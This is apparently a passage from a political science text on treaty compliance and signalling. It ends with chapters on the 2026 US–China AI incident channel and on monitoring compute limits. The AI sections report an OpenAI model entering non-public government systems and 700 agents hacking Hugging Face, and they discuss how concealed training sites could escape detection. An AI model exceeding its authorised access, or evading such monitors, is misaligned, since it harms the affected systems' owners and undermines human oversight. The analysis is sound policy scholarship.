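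After this correction, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing from the second year on. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens countries. Preparing to sign takes effort that an uncommitted government will not make, so most countries that sign would have complied anyway.

### The reply from Simmons and Hopkins

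Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both change governments' behaviour and reveal their intentions. A government that expects to suffer for breaking a promise will think hard before making it, so a binding treaty should also discourage governments that don't expect to comply from joining. Reforms made before signature may even be an effect of the treaty, if governments make them so that they can sign safely.

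They also found a technical fault in von Stein's model. One variable marked the years after a country had signed, so it perfectly predicted that the country was a signatory. The standard estimation method has no valid answer in such a case, though some software still prints a result. The model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 99.9999%.

Besides correcting for hidden causes, von Stein had made several other changes, including to how the model accounted for time. When Simmons and Hopkins removed only the correction, the estimated effect of signing rose from 9.8 to 13.7 points in the first year after a restriction and from 12.9 to 16.4 in the second. Selection on hidden causes therefore explained about four points, and other choices explained most of the gap between the two studies.

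They themselves used matching, as Fuhrmann and Lupu later did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They took six-year periods in which a country signed in the fifth year, and looked elsewhere for periods that were similar over the first four years but did not lead to a signature. The countries in each pair had restricted payments equally often. The signing and non-signing groups were also similar in their openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, which served as proxies for a government's will to liberalise. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatures.

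| Study | Method | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Controls for economic conditions | 18 points in a typical case, with a peak of 27 two years after the last restriction |
| Von Stein | Model of hidden causes | 13 points in the first year after the last restriction, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matching | 17.7 points in the year of signing and 24.2 in the year after |

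The matching result is uncertain. Its margin of error for the year after signing is wide, from 3.9 to 43.1 points. About two-thirds of the matched countries still had restrictions in the year before they signed, so the method left out many of the early reformers on whom von Stein's argument rests. Because the IMF seldom lets a country sign while it restricts payments, a government that decided to sign in the fifth year usually had to lift its restrictions first. Matching on the first four years therefore cannot show whether signing caused the reform or was only possible because of it.

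Still, even the low estimates are not trivial. In one of the smallest that Simmons and Hopkins report, a country a year past its last restriction had a 24% chance of reimposing restrictions if it had not signed and an 11% chance if it had. Signing probably helps in the first shaky years, when a government most needs to convince traders, but it is hard to find any effect after that.

### What a signature is worth if it only screens

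Signing can be a useful signal even if it does not constrain a government. Across signatories and non-signatories, countries restricted payments in 54% of the yearly observations. A trader deciding whether to sell to a foreign factory on credit could lower that estimate to 26% knowing only that the country had signed. The trader would not need to know whether signing had bound the government or only shown what kind of government it was.

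If signing changes behaviour, the IMF should persuade as many members as possible to sign. If signing only screens governments, such a campaign would bring in governments that were not ready, the rate of restrictions among signatories would climb back towards 54%, and traders could no longer learn anything from a signature.

Realists can also object to screening on the grounds that a signal reveals little about later governments. The Dominican Republic had signed before 1967, but its signature was a poor predictor of its behaviour over the next three decades.

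### Setting the price of entry

If members cannot punish cheating severely enough after a candidate joins, they can make joining burdensome. In Martin's model, a candidate decides whether to join, an existing member decides whether to cooperate with it, and the candidate then keeps its word or breaks it. A reliable candidate values cooperation more than an unreliable one does, but without an institution both would cheat.

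Suppose cooperation is worth 8 to a reliable candidate and 4 to an unreliable one, and cheating a trusting partner is worth 10 to either. The institution can impose a penalty of 4, which reduces the value of cheating to 6. Now only the reliable state keeps its word. This is what Martin means by a weak commitment, and the existing member still takes a risk by cooperating. If it would gain 4 from cooperation and lose 6 from being cheated, it should cooperate only if it thinks the candidate is at least 60% likely to be reliable.

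Entry requirements can remove the gamble by screening out the unreliable state, as in the earlier example. Here the burden of meeting them has to lie between 6 and 8. If the gain from cheating rises from 10 to 11, the lowest burden that works rises from 6 to 7. Members should therefore ask more of candidates with more to gain from breaking the rules.

In Martin's model, members notice every breach. If they noticed fewer than half, the expected penalty in this example would fall below 2. Even the reliable state would then cheat, and making it harder to join would not help.

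Martin found some support for the model in the history of trade. Former colonies could join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade while conceding almost nothing. Mexico negotiated terms of entry in 1979 but did not accept them, and when it tried again in 1985 the members, led by the United States, demanded far more detailed cuts in trade barriers. After the World Trade Organization replaced the agreement in 1995, China and Russia each had to negotiate for years to join. The organisation has no fixed terms of entry, which fits the model because the right terms depend on the candidate.

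Members exploiting candidates' eagerness to join would explain these facts about as well. Candidates' concessions consisted largely of opening their markets, which benefited the members who set the terms, and negotiators asked for more when they knew a government was desperate to join. Martin's model also predicts larger concessions from candidates with more to gain, so we cannot tell from that pattern whether members were screening candidates or exploiting them.

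Peacekeeping is better evidence of signalling, because what a government gives up by accepting it brings the other side no direct profit. UN peacekeepers usually carry light weapons and could not stop an army that wanted to resume a civil war. Martin and the political scientist Page Fortna suggest that inviting them signals peaceful intentions, since a government that plans to attack would not want foreign soldiers watching. In 64 cases from civil wars between 1989 and 1997, peacekeeping was more likely relative to continued fighting when the war had been long, and governments presumably valued peace more after long wars. Accepting monitors can thus reveal a government's intentions before the monitoring begins.

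A token cost will probably not convince anyone. In Quek's (2020) experiments on how people judge signals, reported in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a low cost was no more convincing than none when the signaller had already paid it, would pay it in later instalments, or would pay it only after backing down. Only a high cost made a difference in those cases. But a cost that the signaller could recover by keeping its word raised credibility even when it was small. A deposit that members refunded to states with a clean record would work this way, though somebody would have to check the record.

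### NATO's new members and Russia

A candidate's efforts to join an alliance can reassure other candidates as well as existing members. Kydd, whose model of reassurance was applied earlier to Gorbachev, examined the admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to NATO in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (2001). NATO wanted candidates to be democracies, to put their armed forces under civilian control and to settle quarrels with their neighbours. In the mid-1990s Hungary signed treaties with Slovakia and Romania that confirmed their borders and promised protection for Hungarian minorities there. A government that hoped to win back lost territory would have found those terms very hard to accept. NATO's conditions therefore helped to separate cooperative states from troublesome ones and gave the new members reason to trust each other.

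Russia was worried about what the enlarged alliance intended towards it, not about whether Hungary would attack Romania, and it could learn little about those intentions from the conditions. Some conditions made matters worse, because a candidate that reorganised its army to fight alongside NATO forces proved its loyalty to the members by adding to their strength.

How much NATO's enlargement should have alarmed Russia depends on how likely Russia thought a harmless alliance was to expand. Suppose Russian leaders saw a 20% chance that NATO was hostile and were sure that a hostile NATO would expand. Enlargement should then have raised their estimate to 33% if they thought a harmless NATO had a 50% chance of expanding, but only to about 22% if they thought that chance was 90%. NATO's members expected little alarm because they saw enlargement as the obvious way to steady Eastern Europe, but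 Russian leaders had less reason to see it that way.

Kydd concluded that enlargement posed a dilemma because it could build trust within the alliance while destroying trust with outsiders. It is unclear how much damage admitting the new members did. Russia may have resented its lost status, and air strikes that Western governments launched without its agreement, more than any military threat from Poland. Even so, the model identifies a real weakness in demanding entry conditions, which is that members can use them to judge a candidate, but an excluded rival may learn only that the organisation is growing.

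### Who joined the International Criminal Court

A government can also signal its intentions to people within its own country. The International Criminal Court, which opened in 2002, can try individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its founding treaty gives heads of state no immunity. The court has no police and acts only when national courts are unwilling or unable to. More than a hundred states had joined by 2010, including several with recent civil wars, even though joining appeared to expose their leaders to prosecution.

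Simmons and Danner (2010), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, argue that governments join the International Criminal Court (ICC) to bind themselves. A government at war with rebels may want to promise that its troops will stop killing civilians, but nobody will believe the promise if the government also controls the courts. Joining the ICC exposes its leaders to judges it does not control. In an earlier draft, Danner and Simmons (2007) identified governments' domestic populations as the audience for this commitment.

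Simmons and Danner found the unusual pattern of membership in the International Criminal Court that the theory predicts. Peaceful states joined readily because they had little to fear. So did states with a violent recent past and weak domestic courts, because they had no other way to make their promise believable. States with a violent recent past but courts that could already hold leaders to account held back, because membership would have brought them risk without much gain in credibility. Under a simple selection effect, only peaceful states would have joined.

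Simmons and Danner also linked membership to tentative steps towards reducing violence and making peace in the countries that were least able to make such promises on their own. This is weaker evidence than the pattern of membership, since a government may join because it has already decided to seek peace. The same problem arises when governments reform their currency policies before signing.

Governments can also use membership in the International Criminal Court against rebels. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, asked the court to investigate the war with the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group. In 2005 the court issued warrants for five rebel commanders and for nobody on the government side. A government that expects the court to pursue its enemies takes little risk by joining, so its membership is weak evidence of how its own army will behave.

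Leaders can still face a real risk, even after their country leaves the International Criminal Court. The Philippines left in 2019, while the prosecutor was examining thousands of killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. The court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member. In March 2025, after Duterte had left office and fallen out with his successor, Philippine police arrested him and sent him to The Hague. He would almost certainly have been safe from arrest if he had still been in power.

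### Why governments that torture sign a treaty against torture

The 1984 UN Convention against Torture creates a similar danger for leaders who lose power, because members must prosecute or extradite suspected torturers they find on their territory. The convention is mild for governments still in power, because a committee of experts reviews their own reports and can criticise them but cannot impose a penalty.

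Among democracies, membership looks like ordinary selection. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway found that democracies that did not torture joined at the highest rates. Among dictatorships, however, those that torture more are more likely to sign. The Monkey Cage (2010), a political science blog, presents two competing explanations.

James Vreeland distinguishes dictatorships that ban all opposition from those that allow several parties. Under a ban, few people dare to resist, so the police torture fewer people. Where parties exist, more people speak out, some go further than the ruler will tolerate, and torture increases. But the parties also have some influence, and the ruler gives them small concessions, including signing the Convention Against Torture. Torture and signature therefore go together because parties make both more likely, not because the ruler is signalling his intentions.

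Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, argue that a ruler who signs the convention and goes on torturing is threatening his opponents, by signalling that he will do whatever it takes to stay in power. The signal is believable because signing is more dangerous for a ruler who may soon be overthrown. If prosecution after losing power would mean a loss of 10, a strong ruler with a 10% chance of falling expects to lose 1 by signing, and a weak ruler with a 50% chance expects to lose 5. If frightening the opposition is worth 3 to either ruler, only the strong one signs.

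Joining the Convention against Torture exposed Chile's military ruler, Augusto Pinochet, to prosecution. His government ratified it in September 1988. Ten years later British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge, and Britain's highest court ruled that the convention had removed his immunity for torture committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined. His case does not fit well with the rest of the theory, that rulers ratify to advertise their strength, because he lost a vote on whether he should remain in power only days after his government ratified. Either he had misjudged his strength or he was not using the convention to advertise it.

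Hollyer and Rosendorff predict that rulers who sign will last longer and face less opposition, and they report evidence for both. Neither result rules out Vreeland's account, since a ruler who buys off opposition parties with concessions may also last longer and face less opposition. The threat theory also requires opponents to notice a ratification and draw the intended lesson from it, although they could learn more about the ruler's methods from former prisoners. Vreeland's explanation requires less of both rulers and opponents, and seems more likely to hold in most cases.

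| Explanation | Who is signalling | Audience | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Danner on the court | A government with a violent past and weak courts | Rebels and its own population | It will restrain its forces |
| Vreeland on torture | Nobody, since signing is a concession | Opposition parties receive the concession | None about future torture |
| Hollyer and Rosendorff on torture | A repressive ruler who expects to survive | His domestic opponents | He will use force to stay in power |

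A foreign government that took every signature as a sign of good intentions would therefore make serious mistakes. Signing the convention has few consequences for a government that does not torture, or for one that does but feels secure, so a signature does not separate the two groups that foreigners most want to tell apart. Better monitoring could change this if it led to a penalty while the ruler was still in office.

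### Whether high compliance is good news

Most states keep most of their treaties most of the time, and scholars disagree about what follows from this. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers who had served in government, argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states seldom break treaties deliberately. In their view, breaches usually happen because the wording is ambiguous, because a government lacks the money or skill to do what it promised, or because change takes longer than the negotiators expected. If so, sanctions will seldom help, and treaty organisations should instead clarify the rules, help struggling governments and persuade reluctant ones to comply. This approach is known as *management*.

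George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high because most treaties require little. They judge a treaty by its *depth*, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Suppose 95 of 100 states already meet the terms of a shallow treaty, and 97 comply once it is in force. The treaty has changed the behaviour of two states. If a deep treaty requires something that only 30 would have done anyway, and 70 comply, it has changed the behaviour of 40, despite a much lower compliance rate. Raustiala's *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* also distinguishes compliance from effectiveness.

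Deep treaties also create more temptation to cheat, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concluded that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement. They did not treat the many treaties that work without it as evidence against this conclusion, because states may have kept those treaties shallow to avoid needing it.

The currency data are evidence against the idea that governments generally break the rule because they are unable to comply. Simmons found that, among signatories, countries with competent bureaucracies were more likely to break it. Moving from a fairly weak bureaucracy to a fairly strong one raised the estimated chance of restrictions by 38 percentage points, other things being equal. A government needs capable officials to ration foreign currency, but not to leave it unrestricted. Countries were also more likely to break the rule when others in their region did, which looks more like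 a judgement about what they could get away with than a misunderstanding of the text.

Incapacity matters more when a treaty requires a government to do something difficult. Simmons cites Edith Brown Weiss and Harold Jacobson's comparison of nine countries under five environmental agreements, which found that administrative and technical skill was crucial to compliance. The American and Russian delays in destroying chemical weapons also fit what Chayes and Chayes would expect. But ambiguous wording cannot explain the Soviet germ weapons programme or North Korea's false account of its plutonium. Those governments knew what they had promised and had much to gain by cheating.

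Most owners obeyed the rule on tanker equipment even though it was deep and expensive, which is evidence against the view that compliance is high only where treaties require little. But port officials could enforce the rule by detaining ships, so the case supports the claim that deep rules need enforcement.

The two camps disagree more about punishment than about monitoring. Chayes and Chayes wanted regular reporting and independent checks so that a treaty's staff could spot a government in difficulty and reassure the others that they were not alone in complying. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom wanted penalties, which also depend on monitoring because a breach must be found before it can be punished. An inspectorate could serve either purpose, but a government will show inspectors its problems more willingly if it expects help rather than punishment.

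## The US–China AI incident channel and other AI commitments now in place

As Chayes and Chayes argued, regular reporting can help governments deal with problems even when nobody threatens a penalty. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to try something similar for AI, setting up a dialogue on its risks and benefits and promising a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. Neither step limits what AI either country may build. Several other international arrangements on AI have many more members, but they also depend almost entirely on what governments and companies choose to report.

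### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials held only one round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, before returning to the subject when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported plans for a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead.

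On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a channel for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called their discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping approved the dialogue and the channel in Washington a few days later.

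*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's own summary, and the two differ. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due *by* November, and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange *in* November, and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the White House also reported an agreement between the two sides to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese summary still uses "AI".

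Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, but Trump uses the word for AI in general. The difference hardly matters for a discussion, but it could matter a good deal for a duty to report accidents, because a government that did not report one could argue that the model was not superintelligent.

Bessent described the plan more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government would also be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident. China's public summary did not list these areas of work. Bessent did not promise a slowdown, and he warned that "our interests will not always coincide", as *US Treasury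 Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

### What they left open

A week after Bessent's speech, the public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents either side should report, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

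Recent accidents show why the threshold is hard to set. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Both were serious failures of control, but neither had a Chinese victim. A narrow reading of "national security" might exclude both, while a broad one would require the United States to tell its main rival about every embarrassing failure at its leading companies.

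The two governments may also disagree about what counts as harm. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that China considers AI a risk to the ruling party as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore regard a model that spreads forbidden political material as a serious incident, while Washington would probably regard it as free speech.

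Chinese officials seem to be aware of these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said the details were left until November because there was too little time in September. The agenda it described, in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, covered a common scale for grading risks, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what to do if a government failed to report. The last item would be the most significant, because neither government has announced any consequence for failing to report.

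It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination against its security risks. But *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account, mentions neither a session of the AI dialogue nor a working channel. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism. Trump used the same summit to oppose global regulation of AI. The leaders could next settle the details at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected to meet again, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

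### A weak signal and a weaker monitor

Joining the channel requires almost nothing of a government. A government that planned to report honestly would join, and so would one that planned to hide its accidents and learn about the other side's. By the reasoning applied earlier to entry requirements, membership reveals little about either government's type.

A government that uses the channel to report a failure its rival would not otherwise have discovered accepts embarrassment and reveals something about its own systems. Several such reports would therefore be better evidence of good faith than the announcement in September. However, a government could also report minor accidents to build trust while concealing major ones.

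The channel can work as a monitor only to the extent that each government is willing to report its own incidents, and a government can report only the incidents it hears about. Suppose a company notices 80% of serious incidents and tells its government about 70% of those, and the government passes on half of what it hears. The other government would then learn of only 28% of serious incidents. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted whether the two countries would use the system effectively. Lim and Kok also note that companies have no part in the plan, though they run the models and would normally be the first to know of an incident.

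With so little reporting, silence is not very reassuring. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a country has one serious incident in a year. If its government would report such an incident 90% of the time, a year without an alert lowers the other side's estimate of that chance to about 2%. If it would report only 28% of the time, the estimate falls to about 15%.

The lack of a threshold also makes it hard to accuse anyone of cheating. If American intelligence discovered that Beijing had kept quiet about a Chinese model escaping its developers' control, Beijing could reply that the incident was not serious enough to report. The September texts lack the standard for judging conduct that Keohane expected rules to provide.

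### The case for a confidence-building measure

Lonergan accepts most of this but argues that it is the wrong test. She sees the agreement as a confidence-building measure, like the yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention. Its purpose would be to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely to lead to war. The agreement has no means of verification or enforcement and does not change the balance of AI power, so she does not regard it as arms control.

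The two governments do not need to trust each other much for this purpose. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the governments need only recognise that both are vulnerable. If an American model accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would badly want Beijing to know that it was not an attack, so it would have a reason to use the channel even if it had never intended to be open about anything else.

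Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message, since an attacker might also call its attack an accident. Suppose Chinese officials see a 30% chance that the break-in is deliberate, and think that 90% of governments with a real accident would send such a message and 60% of attackers would too. The message would lower their suspicion only to 22%. If it came with the technical details needed to shut the model down, which perhaps 10% of attackers would provide, suspicion would fall below 5%. A useful alert therefore has to include information that helps the victim, and the two sides would need to agree in advance what to include. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria and an understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

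The Cold War hotline offers some encouragement. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments installed a direct teletype line the following year. They first used it in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. Soviet forces could see the aircraft but might have misread their purpose.

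Later agreements specified what each side had to report. A 1971 agreement required the superpowers to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. A 1972 agreement set rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, and naval officers from both sides held yearly meetings to review incidents. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, staffed around the clock, which then transmitted the notices required by the INF Treaty. The AI channel has no announced equivalent of these centres. So far, its most visible officials are a treasury secretary and a vice premier, whose departments deal mainly with economic affairs.

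The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 shows the limits of relying on the government at fault to notify others. The Soviet Union announced the accident only two days later, after radiation had drifted to Sweden and workers at a nuclear plant there had detected it. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. An escaped AI model may also leave traces abroad, on other countries' computers, but investigators can find it much harder to establish where the model came from and whether anyone sent it.

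China and the United States have a poor record with hotlines. They agreed to set one up between their leaders in 1998, but a year later American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, as Lim and Kok recall. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from the American defence secretary. A government may stay silent in a crisis because it has not yet decided what to say or because it wants the other side to worry, and new equipment does not remove either reason.

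### Whether talking leads to binding terms

*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before anything goes wrong. Supporters of this approach can point to Europe, where governments promised in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 to give three weeks' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. They had no right to inspect one another. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 lowered the threshold, doubled the notice period and added inspections that the host could not refuse. The INF Treaty followed a year later.

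The decisive change in this sequence was probably the Soviet leadership's decision to relax its secrecy. Each step may also have made the next one easier, since officers who had exchanged notices for a decade knew what a useful notice contained, and Stockholm gave Moscow some practice in receiving inspectors. But many other confidence-building measures, including the ones between the United States and China, never led to limits on weapons. Eleven years also passed between Helsinki and Stockholm, which is a very long time in AI.

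Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Methods for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon might qualify, since each country would benefit if the other used better tests. Even these exchanges could face the transparency–security trade-off. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials defended the talks in July by arguing that they offered insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

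The two countries would be cautious anyway, because relations between their AI industries are bad. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. The two governments held their first AI dialogue less than two weeks later, which suggests both wanted it quite badly.

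### Commitments with more members

The other main arrangements differ in how many countries take part and in whether they create legal duties.

| Arrangement | Who is bound | To what | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it, and the European Union if it does | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National oversight bodies, and a conference of members that receives their reports | Criticism from other members |
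| Network of national AI safety institutes | Nobody | Share research and test models together | The institutes compare results, with access that companies grant | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Nobody | Experts assess the evidence and governments discuss it | Nobody checks governments' conduct | Nothing |
| Declarations from AI summits | Nobody, legally | General aims, such as safe and trustworthy AI | Nobody, apart from journalists and campaign groups | Some embarrassment |

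Only the Council of Europe's convention creates obligations under international law. It opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect once five signatories, at least three of them Council members, have ratified it. The United States signed under President Biden, but a signature does not bind a state to carry out the convention's terms. China did not help to draft it. States that join must report on what they have done to carry it out within two years, and periodically after that.

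Governments would learn little about an AI race from the convention, even if every country joined. It does not cover national defence, members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use. A state could therefore train a dangerous military model without breaching the convention. Companies not working for a government also face looser terms, because each state can choose how to deal with the risks those companies create.

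The network of safety institutes has more technical skill. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched it in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Its members have run joint tests of models, including AI agents, to learn why different laboratories get different results. This is useful groundwork for verification, since an accusation based on a test is unlikely to convince other countries if their experts cannot reproduce the result. But the institutes rely on companies for access, and China was not a founding member.

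The UN's AI arrangements include both the United States and China, though the United States has taken part reluctantly at best. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and a global dialogue among governments, which is planned to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, only the United States and one other country voted against. The panel reviews evidence on the risks and benefits of non-military uses of AI, but it has no power to recommend specific policies, enter laboratories or demand data from companies.

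Summit declarations are the least demanding of these commitments. The United States and China both signed the first, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and another in New Delhi in February 2026. China also signed the Paris declaration in 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. Other governments may learn more from a refusal to sign such a mild text than from a signature, because refusing gives up some goodwill for no obvious gain.

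Some companies have made more specific promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 developers, including one from China, agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. Outsiders could easily see that some missed the deadline, but they could not so easily check whether a company was following the framework it had published. The reports that developers submit under a voluntary code from the G7 group of rich democracies are also hard to check. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the reports but does not audit them.

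### What would have to be added

The incident channel could become a better monitor even if the two governments agreed to no limits on AI. They would need to list the kinds of incident they must report, set a reporting deadline in hours, and name officials who are always on duty. They would also need to require their own companies to report incidents to them. A standing commission, like the one under New START, could then ask about incidents that one side had discovered and the other had not reported.

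Governments would still need a reason to report accidents they could hide. Suppose a government gains 5 if it successfully conceals an incident, by avoiding embarrassment and keeping its secrets, and loses 2 if it is found out. By the deterrence condition given earlier, it will hide the incident unless it sees at least a 71% chance of discovery. If a government caught concealing an incident would also lose access to the other side's warnings and testing methods, raising the loss to 20, a 20% chance is enough to deter it. This assumes the government values that access, which is a good reason to make the exchanges useful before threatening to withdraw them. The penalty for reporting an accident should also stay low, or governments will be as reluctant to admit anything as Iraq was under sanctions.

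Independent sources of information would help more than better forms. The institutes' network could investigate an incident for both sides if China took part and companies had to preserve their records. The Council of Europe's committee against torture, whose members can visit any prison in a member state, is a model for stronger checks. A similar committee for AI could examine the systems governments use on their own citizens, though the convention's exemptions would keep it out of military laboratories.

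A government could reveal its intentions only by accepting something that an untrustworthy government would find harder to accept. It could let neutral experts test its most capable models before release, or give them the right to question its developers' staff after an accident. A government secretly building AI for an attack would have much more to fear from such checks than one that was not. But honest governments would also worry about the theft of their models, so a refusal would prove little, as it did in Iraq.

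None of these additions would show whether a country kept to a limit on AI development, because no such limit exists. Governments that wanted one would first have to choose something to restrict that outsiders could measure, as the negotiators of the oil and ozone treaties did.

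## A monitored limit on AI training: what is proposed and what could be checked

Most proposals for an international limit on AI restrict *compute*, the amount of computation that developers use to train or run a model. A *training run*, which produces a model by processing large amounts of data, can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. These chips are expensive, use a lot of power and come from a few factories, so outsiders have a chance of noticing them.

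Support for preparing such a limit grew in 2026. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the new dialogue with China to prepare ways to check compliance. Wagman (2026) argued in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that an agreement does not require trust, but that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too.

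### The reference case

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes a simple agreement that makes a good test case. The United States and China would promise to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on listed chips, and to let monitors follow it. An undeclared run above the threshold would break the agreement, but neither country would have to limit the size of its models. Each would get some warning of what the other is about to build.

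National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and other operators of large computing clusters to keep records that would reveal any tampering. A technical secretariat, run jointly by the two governments, would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with lists of chips and other evidence. If the records did not match, the secretariat could ask to visit. The governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

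Daley does not specify the threshold. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four would ban training above a fixed number of operations, and the highest limit, 10²⁷, is a thousand times the lowest, 10²⁴.

Suppose the two governments choose 10²⁵. Researchers often use Nvidia's H100 chip as a standard unit. It can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A site with 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in

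10²⁵ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

A smaller site would take longer but be harder to see. The table combines this calculation with Koopmanschap and Barten's description of how sites of different sizes look from outside.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | A very large site that is difficult to conceal |
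| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1 month | Cooling towers or large water chillers on a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10 months | Air chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | Nothing distinctive, because the chips fit in a 12-metre container |

### Chips, buildings, power and records

Monitors could begin at the factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and three firms make the special memory the chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could already follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

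Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a million chips would be enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 each.

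Satellites can help to find data centres. In one test, a computer program searching satellite images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 MW, but missed all four that used less. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners in this test were not trying to hide their buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government worked hard to hide them.

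Electricity records are useful mainly alongside other evidence. A site that draws a steady 10 MW stands out to the power company, but it could be a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has at least 137 such mines.

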